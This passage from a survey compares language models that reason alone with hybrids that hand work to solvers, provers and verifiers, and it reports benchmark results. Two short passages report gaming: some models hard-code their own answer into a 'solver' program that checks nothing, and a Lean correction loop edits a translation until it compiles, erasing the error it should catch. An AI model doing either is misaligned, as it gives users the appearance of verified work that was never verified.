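```
for start in range(12, 15):               # Ana is free and Chloe is still there
    if start + 1 <= 13 or start >= 15:    # Ben is not teaching
        print(start)
```

This program specifies how to find the answer, by trying three hours in turn, whereas the Z3 version specifies only the conditions the answer must meet. The difference hardly matters on school word problems, because the steps are usually clear from the text. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues measured 71.8% accuracy for SatLM and 72.7% for Python programs, using the same Codex model. On the subset that needs a system of equations, SatLM scored 69.4% and Python programs 43.4%. To write the Python for these problems, the model has to rearrange the equations itself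 first.

Three other systems from 2023 used different solvers. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem into one of four logical languages, depending on the type of problem. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used first-order logic and a theorem prover, Prover9, repeating the translation ten times and taking the most common result. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used PDDL, a standard language for planning software. A human expert must first write a file that defines the possible actions, and the model then adds the starting position and the goal.

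| System and model | Task | Hybrid | Same model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL, Codex | School word problems with large numbers | 61.2% | 23.1% |
| SatLM, Codex | Word problems with systems of equations | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Deduction from short sentences (ProofWriter) | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter, a different sample | 98.3% | about 72% |
| LLM+P, GPT-4 | Stacking blocks | 90% | 30% |

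These models are long obsolete, and the table shows tasks that suited the hybrids. Even in 2023, GPT-4 with a chain of thought scored 98.8% on PrOntoQA, another deduction test, compared with 83.2% for Logic-LM. Logic-LM's headline gain of 18.4% over chain of thought is also relative. For GPT-3.5, the average gain over the five tests was about nine percentage points.

### Propose, then verify

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, let the model guess the answer and had other programs test it. Their design works as a loop:

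1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. If a checker needs a different format, the model converts the plan.
3. A set of checkers, called critics, tests the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, and soft critics judge matters such as style.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the rounds run out.

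For the video call, the model might propose 14:00. That time meets Ana's and Chloe's conditions, but the checker reports that Ben is teaching until 15:00. The model then proposes 12:00, which passes.

Any plan the loop accepts satisfies every rule in the hard critics, even if the model plans badly. But the loop can't guarantee that the model will ever propose a good plan. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of Blocks World problems. When a plan validator reported errors back to the model, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When the puzzle's actions and objects were given misleading names, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

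Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model checking its own work can't replace the hard critics. In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It did worse when it criticised its own solutions than when it gave its first one, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. The test used a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about how well current models check themselves.

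### Guiding a search

*HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to speed up a conventional search for a program that fits a few examples of input and output. A conventional search builds candidate programs from small pieces, starting with the simplest, and runs each on the examples until one fits. This is reliable, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with program length. A language model produces a plausible program at once, but the program often contains a mistake.

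HySynth first asks the model for 100 attempts. It then counts how often each building block occurs among the alternatives at that point in a program, and estimates a probability:

*p* = (count + 1) / (total count + number of alternatives)

The cost of a block is −log *p*, rounded up, and the search tries programs in order of total cost, lowest first. Suppose the possible actions are recolour, move and rotate, and ten attempts all use recolour. Recolour then has a probability of 11/13, and the other two have 1/13 each. With base-2 logarithms, recolour has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 4. The added 1 in the formula keeps unused blocks available at a higher cost. When the team removed those blocks, the search did worse than an unguided one in two of three domains.

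One puzzle required recolouring grey shapes to match a neighbouring single-pixel shape. None of GPT-4o's ten attempts was fully correct, but nearly all used the right building blocks. When HySynth used these attempts to guide its search, it tried about 220,000 programs instead of 450,000 and took one minute instead of four and a half. Across 299 tasks, HySynth solved 58%, the unguided search 40%, and GPT-4o alone 6%. In one set of 69 tasks, GPT-4o solved none by itself, but the search it guided solved 96%.

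In the scheduling problem, the model might guess 14:00 more often than 12:00. The search would then try 14:00 first, reject it and move on. A bad guess slows the search but can't make an unsuitable hour pass the test. The idea is older than language models. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* by Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, which in 2016 used neural networks to guide a search for moves in the game of Go.

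### Models that decide when to run code

The designs so far have a fixed place for the program. *ToRL* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which the model reasons in text and may write a block of code at any point. The software then pauses the model, runs the code, inserts the output into the text and lets the model continue. This can happen several times before the final answer. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the variables also stay in memory between runs, so later code can use earlier results.

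*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model has to learn both when code would help and how to use it. Developers now teach models this through reinforcement learning. *ReTool* (2025) reports that during such training, replies became about 40% shorter, and the model began to use code earlier in its replies and correct its own faulty programs.

Given the scheduling request, such a model could write the Python loop or use a time-zone library to convert Ben's hours. It could also answer without any code, or misread the program's output. This design suits the widest range of tasks but offers the weakest guarantee, because the model can skip the exact computation.

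### Exact execution

The oldest argument for all these designs is that programs don't make arithmetic mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested it by replacing one number in each GSM8K problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with a chain of thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. They also compared its chains of thought on the original and altered versions of 25 problems. In 16 of them, the reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so the arithmetic was the main problem.

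Ye and colleagues extended the argument from arithmetic to planning. They had Codex write a formal description of each problem and then solve it in text. On problems with systems of equations, Codex reached 54.5% accuracy this way, compared with 69.4% when the Z3 solver worked from the same kind of description. Of 40 problems that only Z3 got right, Codex failed 29 because of a wrong sequence of steps and 11 because of a miscalculation.

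The argument assumes the model has written the right program. It is strongest for computations with thousands of steps, where even a reliable model accumulates errors, and weaker for short sums that current models rarely get wrong.

### A short description of a large search

If ten meetings can each take place in any of eight hours, there are 8¹⁰ possible timetables, more than a billion. The formal description needs only ten variables and a few conditions for each. Going from ten meetings to twenty roughly doubles the length of the description but squares the number of timetables, to about 10¹⁸. The model's task of writing the description therefore grows much more slowly than the search.

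Pan and colleagues similarly argue that translating a logical deduction problem should be about as hard whether the answer takes one inference or five. In their ProofWriter tests, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% for questions that needed no inference to 39.4% for the deepest ones.

This depends on each sentence staying easy to translate. In Olausson and colleagues' tests, the smallest model lost some accuracy on deeper problems even though Prover9 did all the deduction, probably because larger problems gave the model more to mistranslate.

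The solver can also run out of time during the search, even though modern solvers skip most of the possibilities. With a limit of 200 seconds, Liu and colleagues' planner solved 20% of a set of bartending tasks when it had to find the shortest plan, and all of them when any correct plan would do.

### Answers that a program can check

Checking a proposed time for the call takes one test per person. Finding a timetable for ten meetings may be hard, but checking whether any two of them clash takes only 45 comparisons. An unreliable model can therefore be part of a reliable system if a program rejects its wrong answers. But the program needs the full set of rules, because it will accept 15:00 if Chloe is left out of them.

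Proof checking in mathematics is the strictest version of this design. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the claim that noon is the only possible time looks like this:

```
theorem only_noon (start : Nat)
    (ana : 12 ≤ start) (chloe : start + 1 ≤ 15)
    (ben : start + 1 ≤ 13 ∨ 15 ≤ start) : start = 12 := by omega
```

The text before `:=` is the statement, and `omega` is a procedure that builds a proof from inequalities between whole numbers. A small core program then checks every step of that proof. The check is the same whether a person, a procedure or a language model found the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

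In AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model similarly makes suggestions and a symbolic engine carries out the deductions. Yang, Shao and colleagues report that it proves plane geometry theorems better than the average contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad. FunSearch, another system that Kambhampati and colleagues compare to their own, uses a model to propose solutions and an external program to evaluate them.

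Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. If Ben's line had the wrong hours, Lean might accept a proof that the call must start at 14:00. Experts can compare the formal statement of a well-known conjecture with the original, but for an everyday request, the model usually writes the statement and nobody reads it.

### Errors that can be located

When a model gives a wrong answer in its own text, the cause may be a misreading, a bad plan or an arithmetic error. In a formal description, each line corresponds to a sentence of the request, so a person can check the description line by line. The solver can also flag some problems. The table shows what happens when the model misreads a time in the scheduling problem.

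| What the model writes | Mistake | What the solver finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `start + 1 <= 3` for Chloe | It takes 3 to mean 3 in the morning | No solution |
| `Or(start + 1 <= 11, start >= 13)` for Ben | It shifts London time the wrong way | Two solutions, 13:00 and 14:00 |
| `Or(start + 1 <= 12, start >= 14)` for Ben | It ignores the time zone | One solution, 14:00 |

The missing solution in the first row and the extra one in the second are signs that something is wrong. The last row has no such sign, because the solver returns a single answer that satisfies every line, but that answer puts the call in the middle of Ben's class. This is a translation error, like those in the Datalog programs that ran but gave wrong output.

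Such errors were common in SatLM. On systems of equations, 69.4% of the answers were right and the solver flagged another 10.0% of the problems. The remaining 20.6% had a wrong answer and no warning, so about two thirds of the failures were silent. On a set of questions about family relationships, the solver caught a much larger share of the failures, flagging 24.0% of the questions and missing errors in 7.7%.

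Sending the solver's error messages back to the model mostly fixes syntax. When Pan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the share of translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. In another task, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and reversed a condition, an error the solver could not detect.

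### Lower cost

A short program takes fewer tokens to write than a long calculation, and running it usually takes almost no compute. A smaller model may also be good enough if it only has to translate the problem into a formal language. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) found that once open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters reliably wrote valid logic, they came close to GPT-5 when both used a solver.

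The saving can disappear if the design calls the model many times. LINC translates each problem ten times, HySynth samples 100 attempts from the model, and a propose-and-verify loop may run for 15 rounds. Someone also has to write and maintain the checkers, or the file of possible actions that LLM+P needs. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that if an ordinary solver can handle a problem, using it directly may be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop. If the three calendars are already in a database, for example, a program can build the conditions from them without a language model, which also removes the risk of misreading the request.

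### Tasks without a formal description

Many tasks can't be written as conditions for a solver, and even a scheduling request may be for a time that "isn't too awkward for Ben". Problems that look formal often depend on facts that people leave out. In one example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises include that any person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4's translation didn't state that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't prove that he gained knowledge and returned "uncertain".

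A model can sometimes fill such gaps while it translates. Ye and colleagues found that Codex correctly took "animals" in one problem to mean the chickens and cows together. But the answer then depends on the model's common sense, which the solver can't check.

Kambhampati and colleagues see this as a reason to verify proposals instead of translating whole problems. Critics can test the parts of a travel plan that have clear rules, such as the budget, and leave the rest to the model. An accepted plan can therefore still have flaws that the rules don't cover.

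### Valid reasoning from a wrong premise

A translation error is dangerous because the rest of the system works correctly. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tests a design that controls which facts a model may pass to the solver.

The model reads a source text, such as a contract, and proposes facts and if-then rules. A gate accepts a fact only if the source supports it, and rejects any fact that the solver is supposed to derive. In the scheduling problem, the model could state when Ben is busy, but it couldn't enter "the call starts at 14:00" as a premise. The model reads each question twice, and if the two readings lead to different answers, the system gives none. In some tests, a language model also rechecks the facts behind an answer against the source.

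The team tested these parts separately. On 240 legal questions that take two to four steps of inference, the best method without a solver got 87.9% right, and a solver with no gate got 98.8%. The restricted version with two readings answered 233 of the questions, all correctly. Its score of 97.1% is not significantly different from that of the solver with no gate. So the solver accounts for the gain in accuracy, and the extra controls mainly affect which answers the system withholds.

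The effect of rechecking the source is clearest on a set of questions about contracts. There, 252 answers were still wrong after two readings by a DeepSeek model agreed. Rechecking removed 63 of them, but also 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, it removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Controlling the premises also takes roughly twice as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if an unflagged error is much worse than no answer.

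Agreement between two readings helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a model ignores the time zone in 30% of requests, at random. Two independent readings will both ignore it in only 9% of requests. If instead the wording of 30% of requests misleads the model every time, both readings will be wrong and agree in all 30%. Li, Qiu and colleagues saw signs of such shared errors. With either DeepSeek or Qwen2.5-72B, their system scored 7.9 points lower on the legal questions than the better solver-free method. Using a second language model may not help, because it can misread the source in the same way.

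### Could better models make the solver unnecessary?

The first hybrid systems were all compared with models that are now obsolete, and building a solver or a checking loop takes work. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, object that such loops need careful design and repeated prompting. They report that, with a better prompt, models planning on their own beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning tests, including Blocks World. Wang and colleagues found that a solver raised the scores of strong 2025 models by less than one percentage point on three standard logic tests, though it still helped with much longer chains of inference.

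Stronger models weaken some of these arguments more than others. If a model rarely makes mistakes in its own text, exact execution and moving the search to a solver matter less. The case for checking depends less on the model being weak, because a user who receives a correct timetable from an excellent model still can't tell that it is correct without testing it, and a short program can do that with very little computation. Better models should also make fewer translation errors, the main weakness of hybrid designs, so progress in models doesn't necessarily favour using the model alone.

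## Do hybrid designs beat end-to-end use in direct comparisons?

The first hybrid systems beat models that are now obsolete, so researchers have repeated the comparison with reasoning models. The results are mixed, and hybrids did worse than end-to-end use in a large test on everyday planning problems.

### Planning problems where the hybrid lost

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compares direct solving, where the model gives the answer itself, with formalizing, where it writes a program that finds the answer. It uses 100 problems each from calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. The six models include four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). When formalizing, each model writes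 ordinary Python in one test and code for the Z3 solver in another.

Formalizing did worse than direct solving in 16 of the 24 pairings of a model with a task, although the paper's abstract reports 15. The 16 include 12 of the 16 pairings with reasoning models and 4 of the 8 with other models. The test favored formalizing, since a model could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan, but had only one attempt at a direct answer.

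A count of wins doesn't show how large the gaps were. With 100 problems per task, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so some of the wins could be due to chance. But direct solving won consistently on trip planning. On meeting planning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with programs, and Qwen2.5, the weakest of the six models, also did better as a formalizer.

One of the trip-planning requests shows why translation can be hard. The traveller wants seven days in Europe, with four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, including a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The stays total nine days, so the trip fits into seven only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. This rule is implied only by the sample answer, which lists one city for days 1–2 and the next for days 2–4. A model reasoning in text can detect the mismatch and arrive at Madrid on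 days 1–4, Dublin on 4–6 and Tallinn on 6–7, but a program that assigns each day to only one city finds no plan.

Amonkar and colleagues found that formalizing also became less accurate on larger problems, though it was expected to cope better because a problem's description grows much more slowly than the number of possible answers. They tested this on Python programs, the more accurate kind, with revisions allowed and the easy calendar task excluded. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest.

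Small error rates add up in a translation as they do in a long computation. If a model states each constraint correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every constraint right in 82% of problems with 10 constraints but only 55% of problems with 30.

### What was wrong with the programs

The few programs that crashed mostly misused Z3's commands. Revision fixed most of these, along with many of the programs that found no plan. The remaining errors were in programs that ran but printed a wrong plan, so the model had no sign that anything needed revising.

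Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 examples from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand and found that wrongly stated constraints caused most of the errors in meaning, including 95% of Qwen3's. In one case, the program treated the start of a time slot as its end. Missing constraints and faulty calls to the solver were much rarer.

They also read 160 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote before their programs. Fewer than half of R1's and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. In the others, the model was trying to solve the problem itself, and sometimes it then wrote its own answer into the program with no constraints and no search. For the video call in the previous section, such a program might be:

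```
print("12:00")
```

Running this program checks nothing, so this approach is effectively end-to-end use with an extra step. Even with this unneeded work, formalizing used fewer reasoning tokens than direct solving in nearly every case.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, a follow-up from November 2026, tested three reasoning models on four sets of constraint problems. It found that the models very often solve the problem in their chain of thought before writing the program. Solving it first is mostly redundant and only occasionally voids the solver's guarantee.

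### How often translations are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One system was an agent that could use Lean's error messages. 87.2% of its translations compiled, but a language model acting as judge accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the 29.5 points between those figures to translation errors, so more than a quarter of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the original. The 29.5-point gap was the largest among the eight systems, and the smallest was 1.3 points.

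Newer models seem to do much better. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, and a review classified only four of those translations as translation errors.

Whole proofs are harder than single statements. In *ProofFlow* (2025), the best system handled 53.3% of proof steps without error. Most failures came from translation, and most translation failures were errors in meaning rather than syntax.

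*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows how a correction loop can cause such errors. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the model revised it until it compiled, which removed the mistake the system was supposed to find.

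### A prover for the questions a model leaves open

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) used a prover in a more limited role and got better results. Each question gives premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. The model writes a chain of small inferences and a verdict. The system translates each inference separately, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks whether it follows. The system keeps any verdict of true or false. If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the inferences that passed.

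The table gives average accuracy for five models from 2025 and 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash). Logic-LM, the 2023 system from the previous section, here falls back on a chain of thought when its translation doesn't run.

| Test | Chain of thought | Whole problem translated | Logic-LM | Prover for open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
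| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |

On the two hardest tests, the new system beat the best rival, Logic-LM, by 5.3 points (FOLIO) and 4.9 points (ProverQA). These leads are averages over the five models, and both are statistically significant. The new system was also ahead with each model separately on both tests, but only one of those ten leads was significant.

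The prover changed 378 verdicts. It corrected 326, replaced a correct "uncertain" with a wrong answer in 19, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 33. It helped so much because the models tended to stop reasoning too early. On ProverQA, they answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the statements that could be settled. Most of the inferences behind those answers were valid, but the reasoning chains were only about half as long as the successful ones.

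Most of the wrong changes came from translations that contradicted themselves. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could prove any statement the system gave it. One cause was reading "either … or" as allowing both options when the text allowed only one.

In the table, translating the whole problem scored ten points higher than a chain of thought on ProofWriter but lower on FOLIO. ProofWriter questions have about fifteen short premises generated by a program. FOLIO questions have the fewest premises, about five, but experts wrote them in varied English. So the wording of a problem can matter more for translation than the number of premises.

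### A model that saves a prover time

In another hybrid, the model speeds up the prover instead of translating for it. The 2026 conference paper *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, by Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, applies this design to syllogisms, which are arguments built from sentences such as "All preac are verde" and "No usni are ramer". The words are made up so that a model can't use its knowledge of the world. A typical set has 40 premises, and the prover has to find the few that lead to a given conclusion.

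Two small models, FLAN-T5 and GPT-4o mini, were trained to suggest which premises to use and which contradiction to look for. Each model picked exactly the right premises in 94% of cases. On the longest chains, this fell to 79% for FLAN-T5 and 83% for GPT-4o mini.

The prover alone needed about 500,000 steps for a typical proof, but only about 250 when either GPT-4o mini or FLAN-T5 suggested which premises to use. When the models were trained without the shortest chains, their suggestions were less accurate, but the prover still needed only about 500 steps with GPT-4o mini and 1,300 with FLAN-T5. Bad suggestions can't make an answer wrong, because the prover starts again with all the premises if the suggested ones don't produce a proof.

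The saving is probably smaller in practice. The prover was basic, and the step count leaves out the computation needed to run the model. Every conclusion in the test was also provable, whereas the system would still have to search through everything to establish that a conclusion doesn't follow. The sentences follow fixed patterns that a program can convert to logic, so the experiment avoids translation errors.

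### Competition mathematics in code

In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models answer mathematics problems by writing a Python script for SymPy, a library that does exact algebra. The script also has to check the answer, for example by substituting it back into the equations. In the full version, if the script fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The table compares this version with the best of three methods that reason in prose.

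| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.4% → 68.8% | 36.8% → 36.8% | 23.3% → 31.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.4% → 91.4% | 68.0% → 80.0% | 51.7% → 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4% → 93.2% | 24.8% → 38.4% | 11.6% → 21.6% |

GPT-5 nano's scripts, without retries, beat a plain chain of thought on OlympiadBench by 13.6 points, which is the paper's headline gain. The same scripts beat the best prose method by 8.8 points. The AIME test has only 60 problems, so GPT-5 nano's 13.3-point gain there is eight problems. Some of the prose scores may also be too low. GPT-OSS, with its reasoning level set to high, solved 88.4% of MATH-500 but only 11.6% of AIME, which is odd.

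Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues report only total scores, which don't show how many problems went from right to wrong. On MATH-500, GPT-5 nano solved ten fewer problems with code than with a chain of thought. Without retries, Llama also scored 5.6 points lower with code on OlympiadBench.

The kinds of error also changed. On AIME, 41.4% of GPT-5 nano's failures with the best prose method were arithmetic mistakes. With code, 56.2% of the failures came from misunderstanding the problem, and most of the rest came from misusing SymPy.

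### Problems that are already formal

If the user can supply a formal specification, a conventional program can do the whole job, because nobody has to translate English. In March 2026, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*) compared conventional programs of this kind with two language models. Each task was to write a small program or machine that provably meets a specification.

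GPT-5 got one attempt per problem, and a verifier only graded the result, so its scores measure end-to-end use. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ran in a loop with a verifier and could retry until an answer passed or time ran out, but it received no feedback on what was wrong with its earlier attempts.

| What to write | Problems | Conventional program | GPT-5 | Qwen with verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
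| A controller that reacts to signals | 433 | 354 | 229 | 50 |
| A function that fits a formula and a grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of a protocol for networked computers | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

In the first row, the verifier ran out of time on another 42 of the conventional program's controllers and 41 of GPT-5's answers. The conventional program took 4.6 seconds on average for the controllers it produced, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5's successes.

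The recursive functions work on lists, trees and similar structures, and some call each other. All three approaches solved nearly all of these problems, whereas the best model in the Datalog tests solved about half of the recursive tasks. The conditions were much easier here. The models received exact properties, examples and an outline of each function, and GPT-5's finished functions averaged only 87 tokens. Functions counted as correct if a search found no counterexamples, without a full proof.

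GPT-5 and the conventional program each failed on one recursive problem, but not the same one. They also complemented each other on the other tasks, where at least one of them solved 147 of the 148 function problems and 157 of the 171 protocol problems. When a verifier can check answers, a developer can run both methods and keep whichever answer passes.

### The choice of formal language

Whether formalizing helps depends partly on the language the model writes. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) tested seven models with four formal languages. Average accuracy on two sets of computer-generated logic questions ranged from 45.8% with Pyke, a little-used rule language, to 65.3% with standard first-order logic. A different notation for first-order logic, used with the same prover, scored 60.4%, though the five-point gap could be noise.

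Some languages lead models to make particular mistakes. Answer set programming, which averaged 53.9%, has two kinds of negation, written `-` and `not`. The models sometimes combined them into `-not`, which the solver rejects.

Egolf and colleagues found an even larger effect with GPT-5. The model solved 229 of the controller problems when it wrote in SMV, a language with named variables, but only 150 in AIGER, a low-level circuit format. Syntax errors invalidated 51 answers in SMV and 145 in AIGER. In Amonkar and colleagues' test, Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24 pairings, even though Z3 is designed for such problems. This may be because training data contains much more plain Python.

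But familiarity isn't the only factor. When Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues removed the retries, self-checks and SymPy, leaving only ordinary numerical Python, GPT-5 nano's score on AIME fell from 65.0% to 48.3%, below the best prose method. Most of the drop came when they removed SymPy.

Translation is easiest when the model only has to copy data into a fixed layout. In *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, Wang and Roth gave GPT-4o, o1 and other models problems such as finding a route that visits each of 30 delivery hubs once. Translation worked best when the model listed each hub's connections in the order the text mentions them and a standard algorithm then found the route. This beat direct reasoning, but the models are old, and people had supplied the algorithm and the rules of the problem. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, the models had to write those themselves, which may be why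 the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

### Enforcing the grammar of the translation

A mask can guarantee that a translation follows the grammar of the formal language. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) tested such masks on 13 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows three contrasting results on FOLIO and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems.

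| Model and test | Translations that ran, without → with mask | Correct answers, without → with mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, FOLIO, no examples in the prompt | 7% → 60% | 2% → 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FOLIO, no examples | 41% → 90% | 23% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GSM-Symbolic, five examples | 96% → 99% | 56% → 36% |

The larger Gemma model benefited most. More than twice as many of its translations ran, and the share of those with the right answer stayed at about 57%. The smaller Gemma's rise in working programs greatly overstates its gain, because only about 35% of the translations that ran gave the right answer, which is only slightly better than guessing among three options.

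Qwen wrote valid formulas nearly every time without the mask, and adding the mask lowered its score by 20 points. Raspanti and colleagues suspect that the mask distorted the model's probabilities, as masks can. But a mask that allows every correct translation shouldn't make correct ones less likely, as Nguyen and colleagues proved for final answers. So the grammar may also have blocked useful intermediate steps before the formula, or another correct way of writing it.

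### What revision can fix

How much a retry helps depends on what the model learns from the previous attempt. Qwen2.5-Coder made 516 attempts at one of the recursive problems without learning from earlier ones, and produced only two different programs. Retries help more when the model sees an error message. In the SymCode test, they raised Llama's AIME score from 25.0% to 31.7%.

Error messages mostly concern form, though. In *Beyond Compilation*, feedback from Lean did more than any other tool to raise the share of translations that compiled and the share that were faithful, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. The Datalog agents improved much more on recursive tasks because they could compare their program's output with a correct example.

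A conventional program can also do some of the revising. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) studies how to find a logical formula that fits given examples. A symbolic search first solves some of the problems without the model. For the rest, the search edits the model's attempts, guided by a verifier. On these harder problems, the combination solved 13 to 21 percentage points more than asking the model repeatedly.

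### Stronger models and larger problems

Stronger models have less to gain from a solver. In the tests by Beiser and colleagues, the small model Ministral 8B reached a best score of 100% with a formal language and 86.6% with a chain of thought. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 100% and 99.8%. These comparisons favor the formal languages, because each best score comes from 16 set-ups for a formal language but only two for a chain of thought.

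A model can also be too weak to translate problems into formal language. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a small Phi model failed badly at this, while a Qwen model did so well by answering directly that using the solver could improve its results only a little. Formalizing therefore probably helps most when a model can reliably translate problems but not solve them.

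Problem size can favour either design, depending on what grows. A taller Tower of Hanoi takes far more moves but changes only one number in the program, so formalizing has a clear advantage. Adding ten people to a meeting adds ten sentences that the model may misread, and Amonkar and colleagues found that this kind of growth makes the task harder for both designs.

### When each design wins

Direct solving is often better when a strong reasoning model can work out the problem in its own text and the difficulty is mostly in the wording. It is also better at filling in missing information. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models translate legal texts into logic and then judge whether one statement follows from another. Several models scored highest when they reasoned over the formulas without a solver. Given the same formulas, the Z3 solver answered "neutral" much more often because the formulas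 didn't contain enough information. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract strictly implies might still prefer the solver's answer.

Formalizing works better when the description is short or regular and the computation is long, or when the user needs a guarantee. *From Errors to Proofs* (August 2026) compared the two designs on 77 scheduling, seating and packing problems with two open models. The solver matched or beat a chain of thought in most of the seven problem areas, but translation failed in one, and a good chain of thought was hard to beat on accuracy. Only the solver could prove that a solution was the best possible or that none existed, and its proofs applied only to the problem as translated.

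A developer can also combine the two designs, as Canoğlu and Qara did for hard logic questions. This requires extra model calls to translate every inference.

When there are many similar problems, a model can build one solver and reuse it. *ReaComp* (2026) turned models' reasoning into reusable programs that matched or beat leading models on hard tasks, with no further model calls. Combining these programs with a model worked best. On real linguistic data, the programs got about 70% of cases right, but only about 30% when the rules also had to be compact. This suggests that many of the programs produced rules that fit the examples without capturing the general pattern.

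## Can a task be split among language model calls without a formal solver?

A solver needs a formal description of the problem, and models often get that description wrong. Another design has a language model do every step, each in a separate call. A long calculation then doesn't have to fit into one reply, and a program can run the same step several times and compare the answers.

### A million moves, one call each

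The best-known example is MAKER, a system from the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant. It completed all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Earlier that year, Apple had tested reasoning models that wrote the whole list of moves in one reply, and they failed at about eight disks.

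Each call moves one disk. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. A program copies that position into the prompt for the next call.

The strategy is the stack-free rule from the first section, which moves the smallest disk on every other turn. The model therefore did not have to find a method or a way to divide the task. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes this as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step.

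With so little to do, the model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and this rate did not rise with the number of disks. A million moves would still contain about a thousand errors, so MAKER puts every move to a vote.

### How many votes a million moves need

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that the right answer wins and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins. Since the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, the original series is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

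1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

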